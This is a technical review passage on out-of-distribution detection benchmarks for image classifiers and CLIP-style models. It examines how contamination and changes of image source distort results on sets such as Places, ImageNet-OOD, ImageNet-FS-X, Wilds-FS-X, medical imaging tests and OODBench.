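Most OOD benchmarks take their known classes from one dataset and their unseen classes from another. For example, the known classes may come from ImageNet and the unseen ones from iNaturalist plants that aren't among ImageNet's classes. The photos also differ in other ways because different people took them for different purposes, so a detector can do well just by detecting the change of source. In an extreme case, Yang, Zhou and Liu's style score separated digits from letters almost perfectly without using their shapes.

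To test whether a detector recognises new classes, a benchmark has to change the classes while keeping the appearance the same. Several benchmarks since 2023 have tried to do this, with varying success.

### Known classes among the "unseen" images

The first requirement is that the unseen images really show no known class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the usual test sets for ImageNet and counted how many showed one of its thousand classes:

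| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay". In other cases, a known object happens to be in the picture, such as a plane in a photo of the sky or a plate next to a table knife.

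Contaminated test images, which contain known classes, penalise better models for recognising those classes. In one Places photo of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a roadside pole, a known class, and the benchmark counted its confident answer as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and rejected the photo, which the benchmark counted as correct. Contamination also hides differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 19.6 points when the detection score was the largest softmax probability and by 26.3 points when it was Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

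Places is one of the four test sets used for most published results on negative labels. TINS, which learns its negatives during use, had an average FPR95 of 6.72% over the four, so its FPR95 on Places is at most 27%. If close to 60% of Places shows known classes, TINS must have rejected about half or more of those images. Whether that is a mistake depends on the application. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image OOD only if it contains no known object, even in the background, but a user who wants the main subject named may be happy to have the desert road rejected.

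Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes. It fixes the contamination but not the change of source, since 35 of the classes come from Species and most of the rest come from other outside collections.

### ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues addressed both problems with ImageNet-OOD. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's thousand classes, so the known and unseen photos went through the same collection process. The researchers cleaned it in several steps:

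1. They removed the thousand known classes and every broader or narrower class. "Frozen dessert" had to go because "ice cream" is a known class.
2. They removed everything under "organism", where the WordNet hierarchy is unreliable. "Herbivore" contains photos of cattle, a known class, but WordNet doesn't link the two.
3. They removed classes that fall on the known side of the most general boundary a classifier might have learned, like the cat in the dog-and-vehicle example.
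4. They spent 20 hours comparing the remaining candidates with related known classes and dropped those that look the same. Nearly every photo of an aqualung, for instance, shows a scuba diver.
5. They spent another six hours removing mislabelled images.

This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because the second step removed animals, the set can't be used to test whether a detector can tell wolves from dogs.

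#### Unseen classes and renditions at the same distance

Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-OOD to test whether a detector reacts more to semantic or covariate shift. With a separate network, trained without labels on other images, they measured how far each image in ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R (renditions of known classes) lies from its nearest ImageNet photo. They divided each set into 100 groups by this distance, then measured how well a ResNet-50's scores separated each group from ordinary photos.

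At the same distance, the energy score and two later scores, ViM and ReAct, flagged renditions more readily than unseen classes, although a detector of new classes should do the opposite. In a linear fit of AUROC against distance, the intercept for energy was between 0.850 and 0.874 for renditions and between 0.755 and 0.779 for unseen classes. For maximum softmax probability, the intercept ranges for renditions and unseen classes overlapped. The comparison depends on distances computed with one network, which may weigh style and content differently from a human, but the same distances were used for all the scores.

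The table gives average AUROC over 13 networks. In the last two columns, the shifted images are the ones to accept.

| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
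| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |

The later scores beat softmax by 3 to 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different collection, but the advantage almost disappears on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues found that ViM tends to give low scores to images that look like textures, that ASH-B tends to give them to images containing text, and that both kinds of image are more common in OpenImage-O. When the known images are sketches or renditions, every result in the table is below 50%, so a sketch of a known class usually scores lower than a photo of an unseen one.

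A ResNet-50 misclassifies most renditions, and a detector is arguably right to reject those. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured rejection rates on only the images that the network classified correctly. At a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score rejects 18.0% of correctly classified photos and 41.9% of correctly classified renditions. Energy rejects 19.3% and 61.2%, so its additional rejections under covariate shift include many images that the network classified correctly.

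Even the small gains on ordinary photos are of doubtful value. Compared with softmax, energy was slightly worse at separating correctly classified photos from photos of unseen classes (85.4% against 86.9%) and better at separating misclassified photos from them (62.4% against 54.7%). The second result helps new-class detection, but it also means accepting more misclassified photos.

#### The zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

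A small change to an image can move its score. In one example, a ResNet-50 recognised a photo of an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and the photo ranked above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images on all the scores. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the network's confidence was still 98%, and the photo still ranked above 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images on softmax, but above only 83.7% on energy and 61.4% on ReAct.

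Networks with random weights showed a similar bias. Because they have not been trained on any classes, their scores should not separate one set of images from another. Their AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was indeed close to 50%, but blurred images tended to score as OOD and noisy ones as known. Part of a score's reaction to blur or noise therefore does not come from what the network has learned about objects.

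All of these were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's labels, not CLIP models, and at least one of the patterns looks different with CLIP. In the 13 networks, replacing known photos with sketches lowered AUROC by 40 points for energy and 33 for softmax. In the Setup-I test of Zhu and colleagues, covariate shift produced drops with CLIP of 9.7 points for energy and 10.2 for MCM. Energy also performed worse under the shift there, but it was already worse than MCM on ordinary photos. The warning about choosing test sets applies to CLIP, but whether covariate shift lowers AUROC more for energy than for softmax needs testing for each model.

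### Unseen classes from ImageNet's own validation set

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, point out that even ImageNet-OOD takes its unseen-class images from outside ImageNet's own thousand-class set, which may leave some covariate shift. They looked for unseen classes among ImageNet's labelling errors instead. A recent relabelling of the 50,000 validation images had left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using a reverse image search, a description from GPT-5.4 and the most similar known classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They found that 962 images showed a known class, and they could not settle on a label for 980. The other 655 became the benchmark, including an image of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

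The images are very hard to detect. The best FPR95 was 64.4% with eight supervised models and 21 detectors, and 87.0% with eight zero-shot vision-language models whose scores were computed from the known labels. Random scores would get 95%. No combination of model and detector in the study got below 51%.

The lack of a change of source can't explain all of this difficulty. Human labellers once mistook every one of these images for a known class, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the original label. The set therefore selects for lookalikes as well as removing the easy cue of a different source. This makes it useful for testing the wolf problem, but it is a poor guide to how often a detector will fail on arbitrary new objects. It also has no covariate-shifted images of known classes.

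### ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X: the same change on both sides

Noda and colleagues built a set of benchmarks for CLIP that adds covariate shift in a controlled way. They made ImageNet-X, the benchmark on which NegLabel trailed MCM, by grouping ImageNet's thousand classes under 558 parent classes and dividing each group between known and unseen. The known and unseen sets each have 25,000 photos from the same source. At least 116 of the parents must have only one class, so some classes have no sibling in the other set.

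ImageNet-FS-X applies the same division to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C and adds these images to the photos. Both the known and the unseen images therefore include shifted ones, whereas in ordinary full-spectrum tests only the known images do. As a result, a drawing style no longer indicates whether an image is known or unseen. The table shows AUROC for the nine methods. IDPrompt, the only one not yet mentioned, learns prompts for OOD images from one photo per class.

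| Method | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 74.32 | 68.83 | 5.49 |
| GL-MCM | 75.36 | 70.79 | 4.57 |
| NegLabel | 72.15 | 68.50 | 3.65 |
| EOE | 77.07 | 71.76 | 5.31 |
| CLIPN | 77.08 | 69.81 | 7.27 |
| CoOp (few-shot) | 76.63 | 69.41 | 7.22 |
| LoCoOp (few-shot) | 73.74 | 68.40 | 5.34 |
| NegPrompt (few-shot) | 80.95 | 75.14 | 5.81 |
| IDPrompt (few-shot) | 67.42 | 62.28 | 5.14 |

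Every method got worse, but these falls understate the cost of covariate shift, because the final figure pools four comparisons. By the paper's image counts, almost exactly half the images on each side are ordinary photos. Writing $A_{ps}$ for the AUROC of known photos against shifted unseen images, and so on,

$$A_{\text{FS-X}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(A_{pp} + A_{ps} + A_{sp} + A_{ss}\right)$$

The first term is the ImageNet-X result, so for MCM the other three must average 67.0%. If a change of style lowers scores, its effects on two of these terms partly cancel, because known photos become easier to separate from shifted unseen images while shifted known images become harder to separate from unseen photos. In practice, $A_{ss}$ applies when a new camera changes images of both dogs and wolves, whereas $A_{sp}$ applies when a sketch of a dog appears among photos of wolves. The paper gives only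 the pooled figure, so neither value is known.

#### Whether training on a few photos makes it worse

Few-shot methods lost only slightly more on average than zero-shot methods, falling 5.9 points compared with 5.3. Noda and colleagues conclude that they lose more because training biases them slightly towards the look of the training photos. But CLIPN, which uses no photos of the known classes for training, fell the most.

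Comparisons between methods that use the same score give better support. CoOp uses the MCM score and lost 1.7 points more than MCM without training, though it still finished slightly ahead because it started higher. LoCoOp uses GL-MCM and lost 0.8 points more than GL-MCM.

#### What changes the ranking of methods

The nine methods ranked almost the same with and without the shifted images (rank correlation 0.90), although CLIPN dropped from second place to fourth. Some of this agreement is automatic, since a quarter of the pairs in ImageNet-FS-X are the ImageNet-X pairs, and nine methods is a small sample for a rank correlation.

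Changing the unseen classes matters far more. Noda and colleagues also ran the nine methods on a conventional test with plants, textures and OpenImage-O, where NegLabel came first, compared with eighth on ImageNet-X. The rank correlation between the two tests, computed from the paper's figures, is only about 0.22. Someone choosing a detector should therefore first consider how closely the unseen classes will resemble the known ones.

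### Camera traps and satellites

Wilds-FS-X, the third benchmark by Noda and colleagues, uses shifts that arise in practice, whereas few deployed systems have to deal with both sketches and artificial blur. In iWildCam, a set of photos from automatic wildlife cameras, 91 animal classes are known, and the covariate shift is a move to new camera locations. The unseen classes are 90 other animals and "empty", for frames with no animal. In FMoW, a set of satellite images, 31 kinds of building or land use are known and 31 are unseen, and the covariate shift is a change of year.

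| Method | iWildCam accuracy, new cameras | iWildCam AUROC | FMoW accuracy, new years | FMoW AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 14.68 | 76.42 | 22.56 | 52.80 |
| GL-MCM | 14.68 | 72.46 | 22.56 | 52.85 |
| NegLabel | 14.68 | 78.74 | 22.56 | 53.73 |
| CoOp | 41.44 | 71.35 | 39.53 | 56.44 |
| LoCoOp | 43.10 | 65.50 | 40.25 | 55.99 |
| NegPrompt | 37.45 | 57.62 | 37.89 | 56.33 |

On the satellite images, all nine methods scored between 51% and 56%, close to chance. CLIP classified fewer than a quarter of these images correctly without training on them, so it probably can't distinguish most of the categories when they are seen from above, and no score computed from its similarities can make up for that.

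On the camera-trap data, training roughly tripled accuracy on new cameras but made detection worse. NegPrompt, the best detector on ImageNet-FS-X, came last. Noda and colleagues explain that training helps the model name known species but makes it worse at noticing subtle differences between known and unseen ones. This fits the methods' training loss, which doesn't depend on where the model places images of unseen species.

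The "empty" frames suggest a further reason. On the original cameras, CLIP without training classified only 7.63% of the known animals correctly, yet MCM and NegLabel had an AUROC of 76% to 79%. A model that can hardly tell the species apart is unlikely to achieve those scores by recognising which species are new. It may be detecting something simpler, such as whether the frame contains an animal. NegLabel's dictionary words would help with that, since many of them could describe an empty landscape. Training could remove the advantage if the prompts learn the background where each species usually appears, because an empty frame with that background would then match the species.

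The satellite results are consistent with this explanation, since that dataset has no "empty" class and CoOp improved both accuracy and AUROC on it. Separate results for the empty frames would show whether the explanation is right, but the paper reports only one AUROC for all unseen images together. Accuracy alone can't be the cause of poor detection, because IDPrompt stayed below 13% accuracy on the camera-trap images and still had an AUROC of only 60.18%.

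Wilds-FS-X is also less informative about covariate shift than its design suggests. For most methods, accuracy was no lower on new cameras than on the original ones, and without training it was almost twice as high. The mix of species probably differs between the two sets of cameras. The AUROC figures pool old and new conditions, so they show that detection is poor on realistic images but not how much of this is due to covariate shift.

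### Medical models

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, presented at the MICCAI conference in 2025, reports the two shifts separately, which makes its results easy to reinterpret. It has three tests, each with 300 images of known classes:

| Known classes | New disease | Same labels, different appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and diabetic eyes, standard retinal photos | macular degeneration, glaucoma | ultra-wide-field retinal photos |
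| Normal and pneumonia, chest X-rays | COVID-19 pneumonia | CT scans |
| Benign and adenocarcinoma, lung tissue | squamous cell carcinoma | colon tissue |

The study calls this full-spectrum detection, but its detector is meant to reject the images in the last column so that the system can pass them to a specialised model. Under the definition used elsewhere, the ideal AUROC for that column would be about 50%, if the system can still classify the images. A CT scan or an image of colon tissue might reasonably count as a new class. The retinal test is the clearest example of covariate shift, since the organ and the diagnoses stay the same.

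For FLAIR, a model trained for retinal images, the AUROC for separating the known images from each of the other sets was:

| Method | New disease | Wide-field photos | ImageNet photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 39.8 | 43.8 | 71.4 |
| MCM | 53.9 | 42.4 | 76.4 |
| MCM with five-level prompts | 66.7 | 87.7 | 82.4 |
| CoOp | 70.3 | 45.6 | 90.4 |
| LoCoOp | 72.6 | 52.3 | 92.1 |
| LoCoOp with five-level prompts | 74.1 | 62.4 | 88.3 |

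Without training, the usual scores can hardly detect a new eye disease. With so few images, the sampling error is around five points either way, so an AUROC near 54% could easily be chance. FLAIR recognises the known diseases well, with an AUROC of 94.28%, but this didn't enable it to detect a new one.

The study's own method uses hierarchical prompts, in which ChatGPT-4o describes each class by its organ, imaging method and typical lesions. With MCM, these prompts raised the AUROC for wide-field photos from 42.4% to 87.7%, a success by the study's criteria. It would be a serious failure for a clinic that wants its system to keep working after buying a new camera, because the detector now reacts much more to the camera than to the disease. One likely reason is that a prompt describing a standard retinal photo fits a wide-field one less well. Such a clinic would do better with LoCoOp and plain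 prompts, which detected new diseases better (72.6%) and hardly reacted to the camera (52.3%).

On chest images, MCM also responded more to the change in appearance (75.9%) than to the new disease (53.7%). On tissue images, it responded less to covariate shift (39.8%) than to semantic shift (55.9%). Covariate shift therefore doesn't always lower the confidence score, and a detector may give higher scores to images from the wrong organ than to images from the right one.

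MCM can also fail when the label list is short. With two labels, the score depends only on the difference between two similarities, so any photo that fits "normal" somewhat better than "pneumonia" gets a high score. With one-level prompts, the chest model's AUROC against ImageNet photos was 13.3%, meaning that an everyday photo scored higher than an X-ray about 87% of the time. A system that accepts such photos needs to check first that the input is a medical image, whichever score it uses afterwards.

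### Models that answer in text

CLIP outputs similarities, but many newer vision-language models answer questions about an image in text. OODBench, by Lin and colleagues, tests ten of these models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and several open models. The questions are about whether an object from a common category is present in a photo of an everyday scene or street. There are two questions for each object, one starting with "Does this image contain" and the other with "Does this image not contain", so a model that always answers yes gets 50%.

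The benchmark counts an image-category pair as OOD if either of two image-text models, CLIP or BLIP-2, gives the category a low score or ranks another category above it. Pairs that only one model flags form the simple set, with about 22,000 questions, and pairs that both flag form the hard set, with about 18,000.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |
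| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66 | 72.37 | 58.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35 | 64.65 | 68.70 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79 | 64.54 | 63.22 |

All ten models lost more than 20 points of accuracy on the hard set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 63.54% to 73.45% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary pairs from 91.95% to 78.13%.

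Since CLIP helped choose the hard pairs, models that use CLIP's image encoder might have been at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues checked this by using two other scoring models to choose the pairs from one image source. The accuracy of the four models they retested changed by about two points or less. The drop therefore isn't specific to CLIP's mistakes, although it could still be caused by objects being small or partly hidden.

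These results measure recognition under difficult conditions, which is closest to measuring accuracy under covariate shift. They give almost no evidence about rejecting unseen classes, because the models never get a label list with the option to say that nothing on it fits, and a yes-or-no answer provides no score on which to set a threshold. A direct test would give such a model a list of dog breeds and show it photos of dogs, sketches of dogs and photos of wolves. The ten models date from 2024 and early 2025, so even the recognition figures may not describe current systems.

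### What carries over to larger and newer encoders

The problems with the test sets don't depend on the encoder. A Places photo of a hayfield contains hay, a known class, whichever model is tested. This contamination does more harm as models improve, because a better model recognises more of the known objects in images it is supposed to reject.

Larger models also still perform much better on some test sets than on others. Using the large ViT-H version of CLIP, Adaloglou and colleagues measured MCM's AUROC at 96.62% on iNaturalist plants and 89.65% on ImageNet-OOD. NegLabel with its original 10,000 words scored 99.40% and 82.72%, which is better than MCM on iNaturalist but clearly worse on ImageNet-OOD. The change of image source can't fully explain these gaps, since MCM also scored only 88.78% on NINCO, which comes mostly from outside ImageNet. Unseen classes that resemble known ones remain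 hard to detect at this model size, and the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* results suggest that this holds for other zero-shot models too.

Rankings of detectors are less likely to carry over from one model to another. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on supervised networks trained on four smaller datasets. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the unseen images were close to the known ones. With fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how badly a low-dimensional summary of the known data reconstructs an image's features. The study doesn't cover scores computed from text labels, but it gives a reason not to assume that the best score for one CLIP model will be the best for its successor.

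Several of the most useful tests have been run only on small encoders or a few methods. Noda and colleagues used ViT-B/16, so the larger losses of few-shot methods and the reversal on camera-trap images may or may not appear with a model like ViT-H. They also didn't test ΔEnergy, LogitGap or ClusterMine. Running these three on ImageNet-FS-X and reporting the four comparisons in the pool separately would need no new data.
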